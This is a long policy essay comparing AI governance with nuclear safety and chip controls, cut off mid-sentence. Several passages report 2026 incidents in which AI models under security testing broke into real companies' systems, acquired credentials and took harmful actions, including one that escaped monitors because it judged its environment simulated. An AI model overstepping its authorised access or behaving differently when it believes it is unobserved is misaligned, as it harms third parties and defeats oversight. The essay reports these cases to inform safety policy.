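Nuclear engineers also can't wait for thousands of meltdowns to learn how likely one is, so they estimate the chance from smaller failures. They use several practices to keep that chance low.

One is defence in depth, which means putting several protective layers between a fault and the public. In a reactor these include the metal tubes around the fuel, the steel vessel, backup cooling and a containment building. If three layers each fail once in 100 times, and they fail independently, all three fail together

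1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 time in a million.

The weak point of layered safeguards is that a single cause can defeat several of them at once. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami disabled nearly all of the backup generators. Anthropic found a similar problem when it tested whether new monitors, which check a model's reasoning for signs of reckless behaviour, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. They would have missed it, because the reasoning that led the model astray also led them to classify the environment as simulated. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, did catch such behaviour reliably.

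*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) finds the general principles of defence in depth useful for AI but warns that many specific measures transfer badly. This is partly because operators can return a nuclear plant to a safe state by shutting it down, while a developer can shut down a model on its own servers but not copies that other people have downloaded.

Regulators also set numerical targets, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of operation for each reactor. Engineers check a design against it by listing the ways a core could be damaged, estimating how often each part fails, and combining the results. Their estimates can be wrong. Five cores melted in the three best-known accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, during roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide,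 or about one per 4,000 reactor-years, although Chernobyl's designers were not working to the American benchmark.

An operator may also have to write a safety case, an argument that a particular plant is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Inspectors can then challenge the weakest step in the argument instead of working through a checklist.

Finally, nuclear operators report incidents, including those that hurt nobody. An American plant has to notify the commission within an hour of declaring an emergency, compared with OpenAI's 83 days. After Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up its own institute to inspect plants and share lessons from near misses, because one company's accident could turn the public against the whole industry. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj argues that AI companies are now "hostages of one another"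 in the same way and should copy the nuclear industry. But American reactor operators had a regulator that could close them down, which made it much easier to cooperate on safety.

### Khlaaf's complaint

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, thinks AI companies invoke the fear of nuclear technology without accepting its discipline. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, start with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found risk analysis. Starr held that engineers should measure a risk and that a democratic society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, similar to the everyday risks people tolerate. This generous limit would allow about 34,000 deaths a year in today's United States,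 somewhat fewer than road accidents cause.

AI has no such agreed limit. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that developers have filled this gap themselves by comparing the danger of AI to that of nuclear weapons, then citing a race with China as a reason to adopt AI quickly and with weaker safeguards. Developers also use established terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults) more loosely. Khlaaf and Myers West say the military may therefore install systems that would fail the tests it applies to other equipment.

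The incidents of 2026 partly support this. Anthropic describes its approach as "defense-in-depth", yet it ran the tests without the models' usual hacking safeguards, so one misconfigured connection was enough to let the models reach real companies. However, Anthropic published a full transcript of the worst incident and agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, access to its records and employees. This resembles practice in nuclear investigations, though no law required it.

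Khlaaf and Myers West want to apply nuclear engineering standards to AI to guard against ordinary failures in dangerous places. They do not believe that AI is as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, and they call the parallels between AI and nuclear proliferation largely unfounded, partly because AI is not itself a weapon. A developer might answer that nobody can meet those standards with today's models. If so, missile-warning systems should not use them. The standards are harder to apply to a general chatbot, because a safety case needs a definite use and the chatbot has thousands.

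### Why nobody can give AI a failure rate

The Anthropic incidents show how widely estimates of a failure rate can vary. The company first searched about 141,000 test transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. It later searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found seven runs in all, or about one in 69 million. Then it rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, and the model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. Two newer models did so in about 30%.

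Each of these figures measures a different situation, so none is Claude's overall failure rate, and a developer does not know in advance which situations its customers will create. A pump in a reactor does the same job for decades, so engineers can count how often pumps like it break. An AI model does a different job for each user, and its developer may replace it within months, before anyone has much experience with it.

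Models may also behave differently in a test than in real use. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. The company can't tell how they would have behaved in a real one.

Safeguards against misuse, unlike pumps, face attackers who deliberately look for failures, so a safeguard with a very low average failure rate can still fail. If one prompt in a million gets past it, an ordinary user will probably never find that prompt, but an attacker can have a program try millions.

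### Whether AI has anything like fission

Sceptics of the nuclear comparison can point out that physicists knew how an atomic bomb would work before they built one. A uranium nucleus that splits releases energy and two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If each split causes two more, then after 80 doublings the number is

2^80 ≈ 1.2 × 10^24,

which is roughly the number of nuclei in half a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb, this takes less than a millionth of a second. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for human extinction by AI. An argument for it has to assume that a model would pursue a harmful goal, get hold of enough resources, resist being switched off and find a way to kill people on a huge scale. Each step is open to dispute.

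This objection is much weaker when applied to misuse, because contagion is a demonstrated mechanism and multiplies as fission does, though more slowly. How much AI helps someone start an epidemic is still uncertain.

The objection has more force against loss of control. In the 2026 incidents, models did some of what loss of control would require, such as acquiring accounts and credentials, but none resisted being switched off or formed a plan of its own. One reply is that without a known mechanism, nobody can put an upper limit on the harm. Before the first atomic test, physicists worried that it might set the atmosphere on fire, but they could calculate that the reaction would die out. No theory of AI allows a similar calculation.

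CISAC argues that AI resembles nuclear winter more than nuclear war, because its harms would spread through connected systems in slow and uncertain ways, as disinformation and distrust already do. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Scientists published the first detailed calculations of this effect in 1983, after the United States and the Soviet Union had built tens of thousands of warheads. For nearly four decades, governments had missed what may be the deadliest effect of an unusually well-understood weapon.

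These replies show that a catastrophe is possible but not that it is likely, and the value of preventing it depends on how likely it is. If the yearly chance of a $10 trillion loss is one in 1,000, a policy that removed it would be worth up to $10 billion a year. If the chance is one in a million, the same policy would be worth $10 million a year, which is less than many large companies spend protecting their own computers.

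## Controllable inputs and inspection: chips compared with uranium

Officials who want to prevent a disaster have to find the people who could cause it before it happens. With nuclear weapons, they can look for the material, because every bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and easy to weigh. These materials are the standard example of a controllable input. Supporters of strict AI rules often say that the specialised chips used to train AI models could be controlled in the same way.

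### How inspectors keep track of bomb material

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a bomb's chain reaction. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3–5%, while weapon designers want about 90%. Reaching that level takes thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so a state has to make it in a reactor and separate it chemically from intensely radioactive used fuel.

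The International Atomic Energy Agency defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material needed for one bomb, including processing losses. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium enriched to at least 20%). The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. A state would need at least 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium to extract 25 kg of uranium-235, even if it wasted none.

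The agency's checks on civilian nuclear sites, called safeguards, are meant to catch a state diverting material to weapons. They start with bookkeeping. The operator reports what comes in and goes out, inspectors make their own measurements, and they calculate

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant opens the month with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 30 kg and closes with 102 kg, then 8 kg is missing, which is one significant quantity. Inspectors aim to detect a loss of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, because a state could turn the material into bomb parts in a few weeks.

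Measurements are never exact, so a large plant's records never fully match the material it holds. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the error could be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also put seals on containers, install cameras and wipe surfaces with cloths to collect stray particles. In 2008 they found particles of processed uranium at a Syrian site that Israel had bombed the year before and Syria had since cleared.

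Safeguards have done worst at places that inspectors didn't know about. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023), an article for the think tank Chatham House, calls the International Atomic Energy Agency's record "extraordinarily successful" apart from Iraq in the late 1980s. Iraq had let inspectors into its declared sites while it worked on a bomb elsewhere, and the agency later obtained wider powers to look for undeclared activity. The agency also needs states to keep letting its inspectors in. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors could no longer verify the whereabouts of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That uranium contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

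### The case for counting chips

The fullest statement of the parallel is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues. They argue that computing power has four features that make it easier to govern than data or algorithms:

- Outsiders can detect it, because large training runs need large data centres.
- A supplier can refuse to sell it.
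- Inspectors can count the chips and work out how many operations they could perform.
- Very few companies make the chips and the machines that produce them.

One of those colleagues, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, developed the comparison with nuclear technology in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). He points out that each kind of equipment on the international control list for nuclear-related goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the leading chips.

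Large data centres are also easy to find, because they need power lines and cooling equipment that show up in satellite photographs. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2, is in Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

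Chips are easier to control than plutonium in one respect. The main form of plutonium has a half-life of 24,000 years, so a state that has made enough for a bomb can keep it indefinitely. AI chips fail or become outdated within several years, so a government that controls the supply keeps some influence even over a country that already has plenty of them.

### Three differences from uranium

Chips have many more ordinary uses than bomb material. Highly enriched uranium has a few civilian uses, such as fuelling research reactors, but a state that suddenly wanted 25 kg of it would arouse suspicion. A company that wants 30,000 AI chips may plan to use them to recommend videos or rent them to banks. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, and that the total was probably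 below half even with Google's and Meta's AI laboratories included. The same chip can also serve customers and train a model on the same day, whereas most reactor fuel needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb.

Second, people can copy the product. Taking 8 kg of plutonium from a store leaves it 8 kg short, but copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place, so the equation above gives a loss of zero. An inspector who arrives after training has ended may find only chips doing ordinary work, with nothing like Syria's uranium particles to show what they did before. Inspection therefore has to happen during training or rely on records that the operator could not have altered.

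Chips are also small and easy to resell. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of these chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Similar uncertainty in nuclear safeguards would mean that inspectors could not tell whether smugglers had moved enough material for one bomb or thirty, which would be a serious problem.

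The third difference is that the amount of computing needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, while physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb. The agency has used the same 8 kg figure for decades.

### How many chips a training run needs

Take a training run of 10^26 operations, a size at which several governments have set or proposed special duties. One of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common choice in 2023 and 2024, can deliver about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second once delays and idle time are taken into account. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run needs

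10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000 chips.

Including cooling and other equipment, each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, for a total of about 45 megawatts. That equals the average power use of 37,000 American homes, and an inspector could reasonably hope to detect a load that large.

Now suppose that better methods cut the computing needed for the same result sixfold each year, as Epoch AI estimates.

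| When the run takes place | Operations | Chips for a 90-day run | Chips for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | 32,000 | 7,900 |
| One year later | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 | 1,300 |
| Two years later | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 | 220 |

After two years, 900 chips would be enough. They would fit in about 113 servers and use as much electricity as 1,000 homes, which is less than many office buildings and factories use. A developer willing to wait a year for the result would need only 220 chips. If plutonium had improved at the same rate, the significant quantity would have fallen from 8 kg to 220 grams, and inspectors would have to detect a loss well within the measurement error of a large plant.

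The supply of chips is also growing. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. The original run would take 1.6% of that amount, and the run two years later would take less than 0.05%.

These figures probably overstate the difficulty for inspectors, because a small secret project might gain less from better methods than the leading developers do. The largest developers will keep using far more than 900 chips, so inspectors could still watch whoever is at the frontier. But they could no longer detect someone secretly training a model as capable as last year's best, which is the main concern if last year's best was already dangerous.

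### Kaplan's disclosure

This problem may already have arrived. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of the models below that figure advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the further remark that many "used considerably less" and notes that the count includes the later stages of training.

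The disclosure surprised people who had been guessing from outside. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that four days earlier Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, had criticised a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations, about a hundredth of the 10^27 he associated with leading models. Both statements could be true, since Kaplan said "most" and Sacks may have been thinking of the largest models. But if well-informed outsiders can be wrong by a factor of ten about one of the world's best-known companies, they can't measure computing from a distance as reliably as the comparison with uranium suggests, and an inspector would need the company's own records.

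A compute threshold is a rule that applies only to models trained with more than a set number of operations. It is attractive because a developer knows how many operations training will use before it starts, while nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) says regulators should update the threshold and combine it with other measures.

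Kaplan's disclosure makes the updating more urgent. In *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said a 10^26 threshold could miss capable models. Anthropic had supported that figure as a starting point but has recommended 10^25 since June. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company thinks it trains more efficiently than they do.

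Lowering the threshold tenfold helps for a while. With sixfold gains each year, a result that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 after

ln(10) / ln(6) ≈ 1.3 years,

so the new threshold will miss the same ability about 15 months later than the old one. To keep up, regulators would have to cut it sixfold every year, and each cut would bring in more developers whose models are nowhere near the frontier. Sacks' objection was that the lower figure could burden smaller developers. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, so for now these would not be very small companies.

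The news was also bad for proposals to slow AI by international agreement. Under Plan A, backslashN's example, developers would publish their new methods, which was supposed to be safe because monitors would watch every group of chips large enough to use them. If frontier models need fewer chips than the plan's designers assumed, unmonitored groups could use the published methods too. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, thought this conclusion premature. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's largest model had taken about 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods would cut this to about 10^26. If so, a secret project would still need 32,000 chips for 90 days to match that model.

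### What else inspectors could count

A frontier developer spends far more on computing than a single training run costs. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. Anthropic's one-year computing bill of $70.7 billion is roughly 500 times as much, so the company would be easy to find even if its individual training runs were not.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want inspectors to look at this larger total. AI companies would regularly report how they divide their computing between uses, and an independent auditor would check the reports. In their illustration, a developer puts 64% of its computing into research on making models more capable and 19% into serving customers. Governments or companies could then agree to move computing out of that research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping it at 15% from January 2027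 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. An efficient company would still get more from its 15% than an inefficient one, but it couldn't escape the cap by splitting its work into smaller runs.

Another candidate is a measurement of the model itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects better algorithms. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards good results. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites figures Kaplan published showing that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130,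 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149.

Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Anthropic would rather combine tests of what finished models can do, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building its successors. Outside evaluators would have access to the laboratories' internal work. This approach would probably gauge the danger better than counting chips, but it would lose much of what made uranium attractive to regulate. An inspector can weigh plutonium without trusting the operator or understanding bomb design, while all of these tests need the developer's cooperation and considerable expert judgement.

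For sites that a developer has declared, inspection could work quite well. Belfield describes a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit in which an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to chips chosen at random. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with a training run that nobody reported. If a share f of the chips is working on a secret run and the auditor tests n of them, the chance of picking at least one is

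1 − (1 − f)^n.

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and its owner uses 5,400 of them for a secret run. An auditor who tests 54 chips at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one of those 5,400. If the secret run uses only 900 chips, the auditor must test 332 for the same chance, which is still a modest amount of work. This calculation assumes that the test always recognises a chip used in a secret run. Such testing also can't find chips in an undeclared building, and Iraq's nuclear programme escaped notice by using undeclared buildings.

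### The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Even a perfect method of counting works only if governments allow it. The first attempt at nuclear control failed on this point. In early 1946 a committee led by the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspection alone would not work, because the same mines and plants could supply material for both power stations and bombs. They proposed that an international authority should own or run every dangerous facility. If a state then seized a facility or built its own, other countries would know that it was seeking a bomb.

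Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations that June, added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before any inspection. Under the American version, Soviet leaders would have had to open their country to foreigners and stop their bomb project while the United States still had its weapons. They refused, and three years later they tested a bomb.

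The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, succeeded with a less ambitious bargain. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA safeguards. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Nearly every country has joined, although India, Israel and Pakistan never did and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The five have not disarmed, and other members have long complained about this.

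Belfield proposes a similar bargain, a "Secure Chips Agreement". A country could import advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. Each chip would have a unique number in a registry, and auditors would make random checks to confirm that chips were where their owners said. Participating countries would share in the benefits of AI, as members of the nuclear treaty share in peaceful technology.

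The exchange is harder to arrange for AI. A country can use nuclear electricity and nuclear medicine without ever making a bomb, so the treaty required most members to give up only something they could do without. With AI, the same model might help both a country's chemists and its military hackers. In their AI Frontiers article, Horowitz and Kahn give this general usefulness as their main reason for rejecting the nuclear model. Withholding chips would also put the least pressure on China, the country that matters most to the United States, because China makes its own. On present evidence China's chips are fewer and worse, but the more the foreign supply is in doubt, the more reason China has to improve them.

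### An IAEA for AI

In 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, supported the creation of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Altman had already proposed one, and Hassabis has also cited the IAEA as an example. Belfield's proposal is the most detailed. Like the IAEA, his agency would write safety standards, monitor whether members followed them, and promote peaceful use. It would start with cooperation between national testing institutes, then add remote monitoring and, later, inspections of data centres. Belfield notes that the IAEA's early safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that its powers grew over decades.

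Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and James McKeon, who both work on nuclear weapons policy, think that such proposals often blur the difference between inspection within a state and verification between states (*Trust, but P(verify)*, 2026). The IAEA inspects within states to make sure that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian. Verification between states concerns limits that rivals have accepted on their own weapons, and its methods vary with the treaty. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's bases and factories. The treaty banning nuclear tests relies largely on a worldwide network of remote sensors.

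The IAEA's compulsory inspections are aimed at states without nuclear weapons. The United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, have nuclear weapons and accept safeguards only at civilian sites that they volunteer. An AI agency closely modeled on the IAEA would therefore inspect Brazil and Japan but could not compel inspections in the two countries most likely to build a dangerous model. For those two to verify each other's compliance, they would need an arms control treaty, and the precedents for such treaties are less encouraging.

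*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recalls a dispute over inspections from early 1963, when the two superpowers were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so each side would need to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government would tolerate, not scientific calculations, and more visits also meant more chances to spy. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests.

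Daley applies this to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. Both might want it because the warnings would protect them from surprise without limiting what either could build. Data centres would keep tamper-proof records, and a joint office would compare them with lists of chips. But the records that show compliance could also reveal how a rival trains its models. If the office used AI to analyse the records, it would catch more violations but also learn more secrets. Daley concludes that solving one verification problem can make another worse. A country that expected a short lead to become permanent would have no reason to take part.

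Panda and McKeon say that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, and they expect the same for AI verification. They still favor doing the technical work now so that it is ready if relations improve. Better relations allowed American and Soviet scientists to measure nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in 1988.

### Objections to the whole idea

Afina and Lewis reject an IAEA for AI on more basic grounds. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons do, and fear of nuclear war helped to create the agency. Writing in June 2023, they saw "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential or catastrophic risk from AI. They also stress that bomb material leaves traces inspectors can measure, while AI is software with uses everywhere that is hard or impossible to contain, especially once developers publish it. They would regulate AI products somewhat as the Food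 and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Internationally, they prefer a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses evidence but does not carry out inspections.

Belfield responds to both objections. He argues that governments already agree frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing models will show how serious the danger is. The hacking tests described above support him on this, though they are not evidence of a threat to humanity's existence. He accepts that a finished model is intangible, but says that training one takes expensive equipment and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors could watch a training run as they watch a centrifuge plant.

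That second reply was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Belfield assumed that progress would continue to depend mainly on more computing, and said the proposals would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly. Kaplan attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Inspecting chips may still give governments a useful few years' notice of what the largest developers are doing. But the evidence no longer supports using inspection as a permanent barrier to everyone else, which safeguards on plutonium have nearly been.

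Panda also wrote a 2026 essay for Foreign Affairs with the political scientist Christopher LaRoche about the trouble with comparing AI to nuclear weapons. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) quotes their observation that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to the public release of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. In a podcast, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is both harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Panda and McKeon nonetheless count verification among the few subjects on which nuclear history offers AI useful guidance. These positions are compatible because a government without reliable records of training in its own data centres has nothing to show a foreign inspector.

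### Deterrence by sabotage

If rivals can't agree on inspection, they might threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". A state that saw a rival getting close to dominance could spy on the rival's project, damage its training runs by hacking or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They think states are already roughly in this situation.

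Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack that everybody can see, whereas a state that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project has to attack first, based on a guess about how far the rival's research has got. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes on AI policy, objected in 2025 that rivals would see too little of each other's progress and could not be sure that sabotage would work. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also examines how far Cold War ideas about deterrence apply to AI that surpasses people at everything. Defenders can answer that even an uncertain threat can make a government cautious. But the threat depends on large, visible targets even more than inspection does, and a project that needs only 900 chips is a poor target.

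Sabotage of nuclear programmes has had mixed results. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, which slowed Iran's programme but did not stop it. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before it started running. Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium, which the IAEA discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

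## Regulating uses instead of the technology: what the computing comparison implies

A government that can't find everyone who trains a dangerous model can still make rules about what people do with models. This approach, called use-based regulation, governs how people use a technology and the harm that results, but leaves them free to make it. Its supporters usually cite personal computing, where governments set few rules in advance and dealt with problems as they appeared.

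### How governments regulated personal computers

Nobody needed a licence to write a program or design a personal computer. Manufacturers did have to pass one test, which measured radio interference and had nothing to do with what an owner might compute. Early machines gave off signals that disturbed nearby television sets, so the US Federal Communications Commission set limits in 1979. Tandy withdrew its popular TRS-80 Model I partly because the machine couldn't meet them.

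Lawmakers usually passed computer-crime laws after someone had exposed a gap in existing law. In Britain, two men broke into Prince Philip's mailbox on an early online service. The courts cleared them in 1988 because typing someone else's password was not forgery, and Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act two years later. Congress had already passed laws in 1984 and 1986, so American prosecutors could convict Robert Morris for releasing his worm. In 2000 the ILOVEYOU virus infected millions of computers, but prosecutors in the Philippines had to drop the case against its author because no law there covered what he had done. The country passed one the next month, but it could not be applied to him.

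Contract law mostly protected the sellers. In 1993 the construction company M.A. Mortenson submitted a bid that was $1.95 million too low because of a bug in its bidding software. The vendor, Timberline, already knew about the bug. Washington's supreme court held in 2000 that Mortenson could recover no more than the price of the program, because the licence terms in the box capped damages at that amount. On privacy, Congress wrote rules for particular kinds of data, such as medical records and children's online information, but not for most other kinds.

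The biggest intervention was the antitrust case against Microsoft. The Justice Department and a group of states sued in 1998, alleging that Microsoft had used its control of Windows to drive out Netscape, Andreessen's browser company. A judge ordered a break-up in 2000. An appeals court overturned that order the following year but agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly. Under a settlement, Microsoft had to share technical information with rivals and let computer makers install competing software. By then AOL had bought Netscape, whose browser had lost most of its users.

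Bill Gates later said that the antitrust case had distracted Microsoft and made it lose the phone market. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, disagrees in Stratechery's *Attenuating Innovation (AI)* (2023). Microsoft launched its operating system for pocket devices in 2000, eight years before the first Android phone, and Thompson thinks it failed because Gates saw the phone as an accessory to the PC. If so, the case did little to harm innovation at Microsoft, though it also came too late to save Netscape.

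The worst failure of this approach was insecure software. Vendors paid little of the cost when criminals exploited flaws in their programs, so they had little reason to spend more on security. Gates made security Microsoft's priority only in 2002, after a series of worms and two decades after the first IBM PC. In Hardcore Software's *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* (2023), Steven Sinofsky, who ran Windows and Office at Microsoft, defends the delay. He says that in 1990 companies lacked the connections and testing tools to send out patches reliably, so a rule requiring them would have failed. That was a good reason to wait in 1990, but lawmakers kept waiting long after patching became routine. The European Union agreed only in 2024 to make software companies liable for defective products as other manufacturers are, and its members have until 9 December 2026 to write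 this into national law.

### The argument from general purpose

The case for treating AI in the same way usually runs as follows:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the computer.
2. Such a technology has too many uses for a regulator to control them at the source.
3. Harm happens in particular uses.
4. So governments should regulate those uses and leave the technology alone.

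Few people dispute that AI is general-purpose. Its wide range of uses means that regulating the technology itself isn't enough, but doing so could still be useful. Governments regulate both electrical appliances and the power stations that supply them. An inspector can check a hydroelectric dam for cracks without knowing how people will use the electricity.

Harm can also happen before a developer has any users. The models that broke into companies' systems in 2026 did so during security tests, and the OpenAI agent that breached Australia's Medicare portal was internal. Supporters of regulating uses can answer that testing is a use, and that laws against breaking into computers already cover it. This is reasonable, but it puts duties on developers before they release anything, which supporters of licensing also want.

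Whether a rule covers the technology or its use is a separate matter from whether it applies before or after harm occurs.

| | Applies before harm | Applies after harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Covers the technology** | A licence to build a reactor | Damages from the maker of a defective product |
| **Covers the use** | A permit to run driverless taxis | A prosecution for hacking |

Governments regulated personal computing mostly through rules on its use that applied after harm had occurred. Many people who now favor regulating the uses of AI want something stricter.

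### Kahn and Horowitz: let existing regulators do it

Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz, who have both worked on technology policy at the Pentagon, describe another difference between AI and nuclear weapons in their AI Frontiers article. They argue that one crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position in the world, while an old AI model is only somewhat less useful than a new one, so it matters less to keep every last country from having AI. They acknowledge that superintelligence might change this by giving its first owner a lasting advantage.

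Supporters of regulating AI's uses would work through existing bodies, such as the Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. But the FDA's drug rules resemble licensing, since a company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the agency approves it, and Gary Marcus named the FDA when he argued for licensing AI. It is also unclear which regulator should handle a chatbot that can give medical, legal and chemical advice in one conversation.

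Kahn and Horowitz point out that having more physics PhDs also makes it easier for a country to build weapons of mass destruction, and that nobody regulates degrees as weapons. The comparison is weak because a university needs years to train each physicist, while anyone can copy a downloaded model in minutes.

### Patel: an industrial revolution, not a bomb

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel favours use-based rules largely because he distrusts governments. *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (Patel, 2026) responds to the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Ben Thompson had argued that no government would let a private company that invented nuclear weapons dictate terms to the military.

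Patel answers that AI is closer to industrialisation than to a bomb. The Industrial Revolution was at least as important, but free societies did not conclude that the state could seize any factory it wanted. New industries made chemical weapons and aerial bombing possible, and governments regulated those weapons. He would similarly ban specific destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, and add laws against abuse by governments.

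The history supports Patel's argument less than he suggests, because when a use was dangerous enough, governments regulated part of the supply as well. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and also requires countries to admit inspectors and declare factories that handle certain ingredients. Nuclear weapons came out of industrialisation too, and governments control them by restricting access to uranium and plutonium.

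He is more convincing about how officials might abuse their powers. A regulator charged with preventing "autonomy risk" could forbid a model that refuses unconstitutional orders. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with a 2018 law meant to keep Huawei parts out of military hardware and a 1950 law written for the Korean War, so officials might be even more tempted to misuse a law written for AI. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November 2026 that a California court had found one version of the designation to be unconstitutional retaliation, while a federal appeals court had upheld another.

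Patel also estimates what it would cost to watch everyone. The United States has about 100 million surveillance cameras. Suppose a model looks at one frame from each camera every ten seconds, or 3.15 million frames a year, and that each frame takes 1,000 tokens at 10 cents per million tokens. The yearly cost is

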